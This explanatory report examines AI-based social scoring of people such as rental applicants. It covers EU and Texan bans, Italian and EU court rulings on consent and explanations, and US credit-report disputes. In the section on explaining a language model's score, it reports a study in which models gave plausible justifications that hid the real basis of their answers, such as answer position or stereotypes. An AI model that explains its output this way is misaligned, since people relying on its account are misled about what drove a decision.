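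The third case is a security service that rates residents on their posts to find possible terrorists. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A resident the service wrongly rated as dangerous therefore could not invoke the ban, whatever the rating was based on. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so a private contractor doing the same work for the service would be exempt too.

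The exemption ends when someone uses the system for anything else. If the police used the ratings to fight ordinary crime, or a city used them to allocate housing, the Act would apply to that use. The Commission cites rulings in which the Court of Justice held that national security covers threats such as terrorism but not road safety or the running of the courts. Even so, the ban does not cover the kind of state surveillance that many people associate with social scoring if the state uses the results only for security work.

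### Duties of the company behind the model

The bans apply to general-purpose systems, including the landlord's agent, even if the company that built it never thought about tenants. The European Commission expects companies not to release a system that is reasonably likely to be used in a prohibited way. They should also build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as this is feasible and proportionate, and rule out prohibited uses in their terms of use. Users must not bypass the safeguards, and they are responsible for their own use whatever the terms of use say.

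For some bans, the Commission accepts that a company can do little more than give instructions and restrict use, because it can't see where its system is being used. The Commission's example is a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions. The Act forbids using it on staff at work, except for medical or safety reasons, but the company may not know whether a user is an employer. The company must still act if it learns of misuse, for instance from a complaint or its own checks, but those checks must not amount to general monitoring of what users do.

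The Commission leaves social scoring out of its list of bans that depend on such a specific purpose. That suggests it expects more of companies under this ban, but they face much the same difficulty. A request to rate a named person could come from a landlord, a journalist or someone about to go on a date. Even when the user mentions a tenancy, the score may be lawful if it is based on rent records. A company could reasonably train its model to refuse to rate rental applicants on their social media posts, since such requests are easy to recognise and hard to justify. But a landlord could ask only for a summary of each person's character, without saying why.

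The duty to act on known misuse also has a practical weakness, because somebody has to report the misuse and the applicants do not know that it happened. If the requests are stored on the company's own servers, the company is better placed than any regulator to find them, but it must do so without monitoring everyone.

Open-weight models weaken these duties further. The Act exempts much free and open-source AI, but not systems that fall under the bans, so a developer cannot avoid responsibility by giving a system away. But once the landlord has downloaded a model, the developer cannot check the landlord's requests or suspend an account.

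### A European ban that depends on consent

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's consent. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires consent to be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The GDPR sets the same standard for explicit consent.

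Consent suits the ban on fake nudes because the harm lies in making the image, and the image shows the one person whose consent is needed. A score does its harm later, when somebody uses it to make a decision, and a person who agrees to be rated can't foresee every decision the rating might affect. Violations are also harder to detect with scores, because a victim who finds a fake nude of herself can see that somebody broke the rule, while a rejected applicant can't see this from the rejection.

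The amended Act also specifies that the company behind an image system is liable if the system is intended to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no major technical changes and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it. A user breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making such material. For social scoring, the comparable duty to provide safeguards appears only in the Commission's guidelines, so a company accused of neglecting it has more room to dispute the accusation.

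Image tools are also easier to find. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission announced in a press release, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, that it had asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. Regulators can put pressure on app stores because many of these apps exist to undress people in photographs. An assistant that can rate tenants usually also drafts letters and plans holidays, and no app store would remove it because it can rate tenants.

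### The narrower Texan ban

Texas passed its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The section on social scoring borrows heavily from the European ban. It covers systems that evaluate people on their behaviour or characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted, and it has the same two tests of unrelated context and disproportionate treatment. It adds a third test, whether the score infringes a right under the constitution or any other law. It omits the European condition about a period of time, so a score based on a single photograph could fall under the ban.

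The Texan ban is much narrower in other respects. It binds only government bodies, so it would stop a city agency from allocating housing by such scores if they led to one of the three results, but it would not stop a private landlord in Houston from doing the same.

The Texan ban also applies only if the agency uses the system with the intent to assign a social score or something like it, whereas under the European ban it is enough that the score leads to the forbidden treatment. Suppose a Texan agency buys fraud-detection software that turns out to rely on claimants' social habits. The agency could say that it meant to detect fraud, not to score social behaviour. A European agency with the same software would have to show that the habits were relevant.

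As in Europe, consent makes no difference to the Texan ban on social scoring. But the next section of the Texan law bars government bodies from using AI to identify a specific person without their consent, either from biometric data or by gathering images and other media from the internet. This applies only if the gathering would infringe a right the person already has, so a government body does not need consent to identify someone from public photographs that no other law protects.

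The same act changed the state's rules on businesses that capture biometric identifiers, such as the geometry of a face. A picture of someone online does not by itself count as that person's consent, unless they made it public themselves. This protects people whose friends post pictures of them. But the exception lets a business argue that anyone who posts a selfie has agreed to a face scan, whereas the GDPR would not treat the selfie as consent.

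Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texan act, and must first give the offender 60 days to fix the violation. People whom an agency has scored can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the act.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

In Europe, a company that breaks the ban on social scoring faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies, even though most of the European Commission's examples of social scoring involve public bodies. Anyone may complain to a regulator, even if the scoring did not affect them.

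EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint the authorities that would receive these complaints, but many were slow to do so. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states. Some of the others may have chosen an authority that wasn't on the list, but a rejected applicant who wanted to complain would have had trouble finding it.

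Denmark was the first member state to pass a law putting the Act into effect, in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. The Danish digital agency's guide to the bans, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, confirms that the agency oversees the ban on social scoring, so it would deal with the Copenhagen landlord. But in August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor, apparently for the newer rules on labelling chatbots and AI-made content.

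On 2 August 2026, the Commission also gained the power to enforce the EU's separate rules for developers of AI models, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). This power is easy to confuse with enforcement of the ban on social scoring, for which fines had already been possible for a year. The maximum fine under the rules for developers is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's resources are limited. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, and its work goes far beyond profiling.

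The amendments of July 2026 divided responsibility for cases like the landlord's. When one company makes both the model and the assistant built on it, the company answers to the Commission's AI Office. The landlord, who only uses the assistant, answers to the national authority. If the Danish agency suspected that the company's safeguards were inadequate, it could ask the AI Office to look into them. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the office would then have up to four months to say whether it will open a case.

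When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the ban, no authority had announced any action over social scoring. Some websites have since reported fines, but no regulator or major news organisation has confirmed one. The nearest thing to a real case is in Denmark, where Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections of prohibited AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). In a call centre, however, the Act's ban on reading employees' emotions, which the same agency enforces, is a likelier concern than social scoring.

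## Consent to being scored in European courts

The European ban on social scoring applies even to people who consent. Consent can make other kinds of scoring lawful, however, so judges have had to decide when a person has really agreed to be scored. Italian courts spent years on this question in the case of Mevaluate, a voluntary reputation rating. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on credit scores, which few people choose to have.

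### Mevaluate's reputation rating

Mevaluate planned a website where people and companies could prove that they were trustworthy. Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, banned it in *Piattaforma web per l'elaborazione di profili reputazionali* (2016), a decision that also describes how the site would work. Members would upload documents such as criminal record certificates, tax certificates, court judgments and diplomas. Consultants would check that the documents were genuine, and an algorithm would turn them into a rating that other members could look up before hiring someone or signing a contract.

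The rating had five parts. Three letters from A to Z covered criminal, tax and civil matters, and two numbers from 0 to 100 covered education and work, with civic engagement counted under work. The best possible rating was A-A-A-100-100 and the worst was Z-Z-Z-0-0, as the legal scholar Galli explains in *Rating reputazionale e diritto alla spiegazione* (2023).

Members could also create a "profile against" somebody else, for instance by uploading a court judgment against that person. They could earn royalties whenever someone viewed a profile they had created, and the authority feared this would encourage people to inform on each other.

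The scheme was voluntary in principle, but employers and clients who belonged to it would include a contract clause requiring workers, contractors and customers to authorise the publication of documents about them. Anyone who refused would not get the contract, and anyone who later withdrew permission would lose it.

### Consent under pressure

Italy's data protection authority banned Mevaluate's whole rating scheme in November 2016. As far as the authority knew, Mevaluate had not yet rated anyone. It held that consent is not free when a worker agrees to publication because the job depends on it, or when someone joins only to answer a damaging profile that another member created. In both cases, the person signs up to avoid a loss that the scheme makes possible.

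Mevaluate also wanted to profile people who had never joined, using public documents such as court judgments. The authority replied that Mevaluate would be using these documents to produce a new assessment, distinct from the information in them. Mevaluate therefore needed the person's free consent or another legal ground, and it had neither. The same reasoning applies to the landlord with 40 applicants, because a reliability score of 5 out of 10 is a new assessment that doesn't appear in the applicants' public posts.

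Some of the authority's objections would have applied even if every member had joined willingly. Mevaluate had no evidence that volunteers or people with awards for bravery were more reliable than anyone else. It also gave members no way to contest the algorithm's result.

### Knowing how the algorithm works

Mevaluate's association challenged the ban, and in 2018 a court in Rome lifted most of it, keeping it only for profiles of people who had not joined. The judges saw no reason to stop private parties from setting up their own rating systems, and thought the quality of the ratings could be left to the market. Their view has some merit. A builder who is new in town, with a clean record but no contacts, might win work with a good rating, and a ban takes that option away.

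The authority appealed to Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione (2021), which sent the case back to the court in Rome. The Cassazione held that joining a platform does not mean accepting its algorithm if members cannot find out the algorithm's "executive scheme" and the elements it considers. It also put the burden of proving valid consent on the organisation that uses the data. But it did not define "executive scheme", so the parties next disputed how much detail members needed.

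In 2022, the Rome court found that Mevaluate had disclosed too little. The scheme's rules showed which factors counted for more or less, but not how much each one counted or how they combined. Mevaluate appealed in turn, and in October 2023 the highest court ruled in its favour. According to the Italian legal news service QuotidianoPiù (2023), the judges required an unambiguous and detailed description of a procedure that produces a result in a finite time. Members did not need to be told the mathematics or the exact weight of each factor. Consent did not depend on whether the criteria were sensible.

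Galli argues that Mevaluate's description failed even this test. The rules gave recent events more weight than old ones but did not specify whether age was counted in months or years. They also weighted broken civil obligations by gravity without defining gravity.

Galli uses invented numbers to show why this matters. Suppose crimes against the person have a starting value of 10 and a weight of 5, while offences against public decency have a starting value of 5 and a weight of 10. If the algorithm multiplies the two figures, both come to 50, so an aggravated assault damages a rating no more than indecent exposure does. Members who knew only that assault had the higher starting value would expect it to do more damage.

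Accounts of the outcome differ. QuotidianoPiù reported that the highest court had sent the case back to Rome again. But Rapisarda (2023), in *Autodeterminazione informativa e trattamento algoritmico dei dati personali*, writes that the court settled the dispute and annulled the authority's ban, and Galli also calls the ruling final. By then, Mevaluate's ratings were available through a related association, Crop News. Its members could still report a non-member's offence or breach of contract, but non-members were not rated. The one part of the ban that the Rome court had upheld in 2018 therefore seems to have had a lasting effect.

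The highest court never ruled on bargaining power. Both times it decided the case on how well Mevaluate had explained the algorithm, and did not rule on the contract clauses. Yet an explanation does little for a worker who has to sign to get the job. *Mito del consenso e rating reputazionale* (Brutti, 2024) similarly argues that a right to an explanation is not always an effective remedy. The clause had apparently disappeared from the scheme's rules by 2023. If it returned, the authority would have a strong case under the GDPR, which requires that people be able to refuse consent without suffering for it.

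### Article 22 and its exceptions

The Mevaluate case began before the GDPR applied, so the judges used older Italian law. Article 22, the GDPR's main rule on automated scoring, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so people are protected even if they never object.

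Genicot traces the rule to a 1978 French law and to GAMIN, a scoring system that the French health ministry designed in 1970. GAMIN used infants' health certificates, which included the parents' occupations, to identify children at risk of disability. Those it identified could be required to attend special education, and it identified children from poor families more often. The resulting criticism helped bring about the French ban on fully automated decisions.

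Under the exceptions in Article 22, an organisation may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Even when a person has consented or the contract exception applies, they can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Galli concludes that Mevaluate could not have denied its members the right to contest a decision if Article 22 had applied.

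The landlord in the earlier example rings only the five applicants with the highest scores. Nobody considers the other 35, so the decision to reject them is probably fully automated, and losing the chance of a home is probably a significant effect. The landlord does not have their consent and would struggle to argue that automation was necessary for the contract, since a person can read 40 applications in an evening.

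The landlord can avoid Article 22 by reading all 40 profiles and giving real thought to each, even if this leads to the same five names. A landlord who glances at the profiles would still be breaking the rule, but an applicant could hardly prove it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the contract exception so that an organisation could rely on it even if a human could have made the decision. That would remove the obvious objection to the landlord's argument. The proposal is not yet law, so Article 22 is unchanged.

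### Credit scores as decisions

Article 22 seemed to have a gap where one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gives banks and landlords ratings of people's ability to pay. After a bank refused a man a loan because of a poor score, he asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms and withheld the rest as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision, so any duty to explain was the bank's. But the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

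The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score can be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the Court also classed the scoring as profiling, because it predicted people's behaviour from that of similar people.

The ruling left credit scores legal, but it required an agency whose scores are decisive to qualify for one of the three exceptions. Germany had a law on scoring that might have provided one, but the Court seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR. In 2024, the German government proposed a replacement that would have barred scorers from using, among other things, people's names, home addresses or social network data. Social network data is much of what the landlord's agent reads. Parliament had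 not passed the bill when the February 2025 election ended its term.

SCHUFA responded that its customers considered the score important but usually did not base their decisions on it alone, which would put those decisions outside the ruling. An outsider cannot easily check this, because it depends on how each bank uses the score. SCHUFA also announced a simpler score, ranging from 100 to 999 points, that people would be able to work out themselves from 12 criteria.

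The second case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month. An automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that the customer might not be able to pay. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a list of every step in the calculation is enough.

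The Court suggested that an agency could instead show how different data would have changed the result. For instance, it might tell the customer that they would have passed with one fewer missed payment. An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Like the Italian judges, the Court of Justice did not think people needed the mathematics behind a score. But the two courts dealt with different stages of scoring. Mevaluate's members needed a general description beforehand to decide whether to join, while the phone customer needed an explanation of a particular result to decide whether to dispute it.

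### Why people disclose their scores

Even when people understand a score and are free to keep it to themselves, they can face pressure to reveal it. The American law professor Scott Peppet described how this works in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), drawing on economists' work on why sellers reveal the quality of their goods.

Suppose five people with verified reliability scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 apply for a flat. Each knows their own score and may show it to the landlord or stay silent. The landlord knows the five scores but not who has which, and treats each silent applicant as having the average score of all the silent applicants.

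| Scores of those still silent | How the landlord treats them | Who does better by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | as 60 | 100 and 80 |
| 60, 40, 20 | as 40 | 60 |
| 40, 20 | as 30 | 40 |
| 20 | as 20 | nobody |

At first, the landlord assumes that every applicant scores 60. That is too low for the two applicants with 100 and 80, so they show their scores. The other three average 40, which gives the applicant with 60 a reason to disclose as well. The remaining two average 30, so the applicant with 40 also discloses. The last applicant gains nothing by disclosing, but the landlord can work out the missing score anyway.

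Each applicant has freely made a sensible choice. A consent rule is of little use here, because everyone who disclosed a score agreed to. The Rome court's argument about private autonomy has the same weakness. A builder with a clean record gains from a voluntary rating, but other builders then look worse for not having one.

The argument depends on several assumptions. Applicants must be able to prove their scores, or the landlord could not trust what they disclose. Proving a score must take no money or effort, or some applicants would not bother. The landlord must know that everybody has a score, and must draw the right conclusion when an applicant does not disclose one. The applicants must care only about how the landlord treats them.

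The process can stop early if applicants find disclosure burdensome. If obtaining the proof is as unwelcome to an applicant as losing 15 points, the applicants with 100, 80 and 60 still disclose, because each gains at least 20 points. The applicant with 40 would gain only 10, so the last two stay silent and the landlord treats both as 30. The process also stops if the landlord draws no conclusion from silence and keeps treating silent applicants as average. Then only the applicants with 100 and 80 disclose.

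People who value their privacy can protect others. Suppose the applicant who scores 100 refuses to disclose on principle, and the landlord takes this into account. The applicants with 80 and 60 still disclose, but the other three now average about 53, so those with 40 and 20 are better off silent. However, the landlord's estimate for the applicant with 100 is then almost 47 points too low, so few people are likely to refuse.

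A law can also stop the process by forbidding the landlord to use the score. Just forbidding the landlord to ask for it would not be enough, because the applicants with the best scores would volunteer them. The European ban on social scoring can work by prohibiting use, although it does not cover every score that people might feel pushed to disclose.

Mevaluate would have met most of Peppet's conditions. Its consultants checked the documents, its ratings were easy to compare, and an employer could see who didn't have a rating.

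A landlord can use an AI agent to guess each applicant's score from public posts, instead of treating those who stay silent as average. If the agent guesses 35 for an applicant whose verified score is 60, she has a reason to disclose her score even if nobody else does. An applicant with a score of 40 whom the agent has rated at 70 will keep quiet. Bad guesses therefore put the most pressure on people who are underrated, because they have to hand over private records to correct a score they never agreed to.

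### Explaining a language model's score

The courts in these cases assumed that a scorer uses a method it can explain. Galli notes that Mevaluate's algorithm was a fixed sequence of instructions and had not learned its rules from data. The company could have explained it in full. A language model that rates "reliability" from a few hundred posts has no list of factors and weights that anyone could publish.

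The landlord could tell applicants which model the agent uses, what its instructions are and which websites it reads. But an applicant could not tell from this whether a joke about being broke would lower her score by one point, by four or not at all. A court that followed the 2023 ruling would probably find that she did not know enough to consent, because the landlord has not described a procedure for turning her posts into a score.

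An explanation is easier to provide afterwards, because the model can write one. It would be concise and intelligible, as the Court of Justice requires, but it might not describe what the model did. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave two models example questions in which the first answer was always correct. The models then tended to choose the first answer to new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it without mentioning the pattern. On other questions, they gave answers that matched social stereotypes and cited other reasons. These models are old, but a newer model's explanation would still need checking.

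The approach the Court suggested in the Austrian case is more promising because it does not rely on the model's explanation of its score. The landlord could remove the photograph of the dog and have the agent rate the applicant again, repeating the test several times because a model can give different scores for the same material. If her score usually rises from 5 to 7, the photograph mattered, even if the written explanation did not mention it. The landlord would also need a saved copy of the posts and instructions, and access to the same version of the model. Testing every combination of several hundred posts would be impossible, so the landlord might miss posts that affect the score only in combination.

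Such tests help an applicant dispute her score, but they come too late for her to decide whether to be scored. The landlord could give her that choice by using the model only to extract facts from documents, such as the number of rent payments made on time, and using a published formula to calculate the score. She would then know in advance what counted and by how much, and could point to any payment the model missed.

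## Errors and disputes in US credit reporting

The main protection Americans have against a wrong credit score is the right to dispute the records behind it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the credit bureaus that keep these records may hold files on almost every adult without consent, but they must let people see their files and must investigate disputed entries. Disputes have corrected many errors, even though the bureaus often investigate them badly. Disputes would do little for someone an AI agent had scored from public posts, because the agent may leave no file to dispute.

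### Credit files without consent

Three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect information from lenders, debt collectors and courts and sell it as credit reports. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows them to supply a report only for certain purposes, including decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and housing. Employers need a person's written authorisation to get a report, but most other purposes don't require consent.

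A consent rule would make the reports much less useful. People with unpaid debts would refuse consent, or withdraw it after missing a payment. Lenders would then suspect anyone without a file, so most people would agree anyway, like the applicants in Peppet's argument who disclosed their scores.

The act instead gives people protections that Maneesha Mithal, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), summarised for a Senate committee in 2013. Bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", though the law does not expect perfection. Lenders and others who supply information must correct any mistakes they discover. Anyone who turns a person down because of a report must tell them so, and must explain that they can get a free copy from the bureau and dispute any errors.

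### One disputed loan

The credit report of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. The loan lowered her score by about 85 points and stopped her from buying a more accessible home for herself and her disabled father. ProPublica (2026) followed her attempts to get it removed.

The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires a credit bureau to investigate, free of charge, when a borrower tells it that an entry in her file is wrong. The bureau has 30 days, or 45 if she sends more relevant information during that time. It must pass the dispute and her evidence on to the lender within five business days. It may drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, for instance because she has sent too little information, but it must give her its reasons.

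Bureaus and lenders exchange disputes through a shared computer system called e-OSCAR. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax describes how the company, which handles about 765,000 disputes a month, used the system. Equifax reduced a typical dispute to one or two numeric codes, sometimes with a line of text, and attached any documents. People who complained online had to choose from ready-made descriptions that covered less than a quarter of the codes. The lender replied with a two-digit code to confirm that the entry was right or to have Equifax change or delete it. Equifax followed the vast majority of these replies without reviewing them, even if the borrower's documents contradicted them.

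This procedure works well when a lender has sent the bureau something different from what is in its own records. If the lender's records are wrong too, checking the entry against them won't reveal the mistake.

If the lender confirms an entry, the entry stays in the file and the bureau tells the borrower it has been verified. She can then add a short statement of her side, which the bureau may limit to 100 words. If the entry is wrong or nobody can verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it. At her request, the bureau must also notify anyone she names who received her report in the past six months, or in the past two years if they obtained it for employment purposes. But the lender who turned her down does not have to reconsider.

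Sheppard disputed the loan twice with the bureaus, then complained to the CFPB, which forwards complaints to companies and publishes data on how they respond. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. In December 2025, she disputed it again by certified mail and enclosed a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for it. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the dispute came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

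An error may return to a credit report even after a successful dispute. A bureau may restore a deleted entry only if the company that supplied it certifies that it is accurate, and the bureau must then notify the borrower. The CFPB found that Equifax generally blocked a deleted entry from returning only if the new version matched the old one almost exactly. A false debt could therefore reappear after the lender sold it to a debt collector, who reported it under a different company name.

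### How many reports contain errors

The best-known estimate of error rates comes from a study that the FTC published after reporting to Congress in December 2012. The researchers recruited 1,001 people who matched the general public in demographics and credit scores. A trained assistant reviewed each person's reports from the three bureaus with them, 2,968 reports in all. The researchers encouraged people who found a possible error that could affect their credit to dispute it in the usual way. They then obtained new reports and had the company behind the FICO credit score recalculate the scores.

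| Outcome | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged an error that could matter and disputed it | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Saw their credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | about 50 | 5% |

People often cite this study as showing that one in five Americans has an error in a credit report. For most of them, the error made little difference. Only the one person in 20 who moved to a better tier had probably been at risk of paying more for credit. About one person in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

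The study counted any change to a report as proof of an error. This could overstate the error rate, because bureaus must delete even accurate entries if nobody can verify them. This method could also miss errors that a lender had wrongly confirmed or that the participant did not notice. People checking their reports without a trained assistant would probably find fewer errors than these participants did.

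In a follow-up, the FTC surveyed 121 participants who still had at least one unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 now accepted that the disputed information was right, while 84 still thought that some of it was wrong. Of those 84, 42 planned to give up anyway, 38 planned to continue and four were undecided. The survey did not measure how many of them were right. Deleted information had reappeared for only two people, about 1% of those whose reports had changed.

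No study of the same quality seems to have replaced the one from 2012. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) still relied on the 2012 study's error rates in a February 2026 letter, and cited the growing number of complaints as further evidence of inaccurate reports. But complaints are a poor measure of errors, because one person can file many and some people complain about entries that are true.

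### Enforcement against the bureaus

In January 2025, the CFPB took action against two of the three bureaus. It found that Equifax's staff had not looked at most of the documents people submitted online, and that the company had told about 250,000 people their disputes were still under investigation when they were not. In some letters, Equifax said it had both verified and deleted the same entry.

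Equifax agreed to pay $15 million without admitting or denying most of the findings. That is less than $2 for each dispute it handles in a year, so the money alone would do little to change its behaviour. The order also requires better dispute procedures, including an improved website and fairer treatment of people who dispute the same entry repeatedly. Equifax had about a year to make many of the changes and must keep to them for another five years.

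The CFPB sued Experian over similar practices, accusing it of routinely passing disputes to lenders and adopting their answers, even when Experian had evidence that a lender was unreliable. Experian denies this. According to the CFPB's case summary, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the court refused to dismiss the case in October 2025, and the two sides were still gathering evidence after another ruling in January 2026. ProPublica found that the agency had also approved an action against TransUnion in July 2024 but never brought it. Settlement talks ended soon after the new administration took office.

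The CFPB has since lost much of its capacity to bring such cases. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the agency had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of companies and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The agency had started one new case under its new priorities, compared with eight to 56 a year in the past. Its staff shrank by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026. *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency also wants to cut its workforce by 67%, but that a judge has put mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director.

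ProPublica's figures suggest that this matters to people with errors in their files. Of the complaints the CFPB forwarded to it, Experian resolved nearly 20% in the customer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, the only one of the three under the new order, had no similar decline.

Regulatory pressure is a plausible explanation, but the order did not specifically mention these complaints, and TransUnion attributes its decline to a change in how it handles complaints from third parties. The CFPB also found that companies had used different definitions of relief. The three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with some non-monetary relief, such as a correction, in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024, because there were so many more complaints. Given Experian's low rate, nearly all of the 2.1 million must have come from Equifax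 and TransUnion.

State attorneys general, the FTC and people like Sheppard can still sue. But the FTC cannot routinely inspect the bureaus, and a lawsuit is a slow way to correct an entry for someone trying to buy a house.

### When AI writes the disputes

General-purpose AI can help people dispute errors in their credit reports. An assistant can read all three reports, point out an unfamiliar loan, find the relevant documents and write to each bureau. Participants in the FTC study had similar help, and 79% of those who disputed something got at least one change. An AI agent can also track deadlines and send follow-up letters, which might help some people who would otherwise give up.

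A well-written dispute is of limited use if the bureau reduces it to a two-digit code or never reads the attachments. The bureaus have few people to read them. TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million entries in 2021, or more than 220,000 entries each, although it has since added staff. Language models could help with this too, for example by flagging a letter from a loan's account manager that contradicts the lender's reply. But a bureau has little reason to pay for this unless a regulator or a court makes careless investigations expensive.

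The CFPB received just over 150,000 complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2019. In 2025 it received about 5.8 million, or 88% of all its complaints, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Bracken (2026) reports in *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* that the agency sent companies about as many complaints in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

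The CFPB blames social media influencers, AI tools and credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the CFPB believes that language models and AI agents help bad actors submit large numbers of "duplicative and spurious" complaints. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Mullins claims that credit repair firms are behind 95% to 98% of complaints.

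The most concrete evidence comes from a fraud analyst's blog post, Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (2026). The analyst found that about 2 million of 3.8 million long complaint texts were extremely similar to others, and linked 93,000 complaints to a single text from TikTok. People are copying complaints on a huge scale, which does not require AI. The copied complaints are not necessarily false, since someone with a real error may also use a template.

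Mass disputes can succeed even when the disputed debts are real, because a bureau must delete whatever nobody verifies in time. The CFPB found that Equifax had sometimes deleted entries whether or not the lender had confirmed them. If bureaus delete enough accurate entries, lenders will trust credit reports less and may charge careful borrowers more.

Attempts to stop the flood also affect people whose credit reports contain real errors. In 2025, companies returned about 470,000 complaints to the CFPB on suspicion of fraud, and one national bureau accounted for more than 90% of them. Fraudsters have no obvious reason to favor one bureau so heavily, so that bureau was probably much quicker than the others to suspect fraud. Sheppard's postcard shows how such suspicion can affect a genuine dispute.

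The CFPB now requires people who create online accounts to verify an email address and a phone number, and tells them to dispute errors with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency. The National Consumer Law Center, in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, objects that the agency has given no evidence of widespread abuse and is putting up barriers to legitimate complaints. GAO could not verify the agency's claims about abuse. In summer 2026, the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing the text of complaints, which will make it harder for outsiders to judge how many are copies.

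### Disputing a deleted AI profile

Sheppard knew which companies to write to, could see the false entry and had a letter that contradicted it. Suppose instead that the landlord with 40 applicants is in Houston, and the agent rates one applicant 5 out of 10, partly because of a dog that belongs to her sister. If the landlord deletes the profile once the flat is rented, the applicant would have great difficulty disputing anything in it.

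First, there may be no credit bureau involved. The act covers companies that regularly engage in "assembling or evaluating" information about people, for a fee, to supply reports to third parties. The landlord keeps the profile private and so falls outside this definition. The AI company comes closer to meeting it, since it charges for a model that gathers and evaluates information for its customers. But *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026) explains that courts have also asked whether a supplier intended its information for one of the purposes in the act. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant can argue that it had no such intention. FTC staff have also long held that selling software for compiling reports does not make a company a bureau.

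The CFPB tried to extend the Fair Credit Reporting Act to cases more like this one. In 2024, it suggested that a software company could count as a consumer reporting agency if its software assembled or evaluated information about workers to produce reports for employers. It also proposed a rule that could make information a consumer report because of how the recipient used it, regardless of what the supplier intended. It withdrew both in May 2025. A court might still decide that the act covers an AI company, but the applicant would have to bring a difficult case to get that ruling.

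A tenant would be better off if the landlord had bought her rating from a specialist firm. In 2013, the FTC warned six websites that shared rental histories with landlords that they might have to comply with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A firm that used AI to rate tenants for landlords would have trouble denying that this was the purpose of its reports.

Second, the right to dispute applies to information in a file, which the act defines as information a bureau has "recorded and retained". Deleting personal data usually protects people's privacy, but here it also destroys the evidence of a mistake. If the landlord's agent had confused the applicant with a stranger, neither she nor a court could discover the error from a deleted profile.

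The lack of a shared file also makes it harder to correct an error for good. When a bureau removes a false debt, later lenders should see the corrected report. But if an applicant convinces one landlord that the dog in a photograph is her sister's, the next landlord's agent may find the same photograph and again conclude that the dog is hers.

Third, the applicant would probably not be told that the agent's profile contributed to her rejection, because the duty to tell her would apply only if the profile counted as a report from a bureau.

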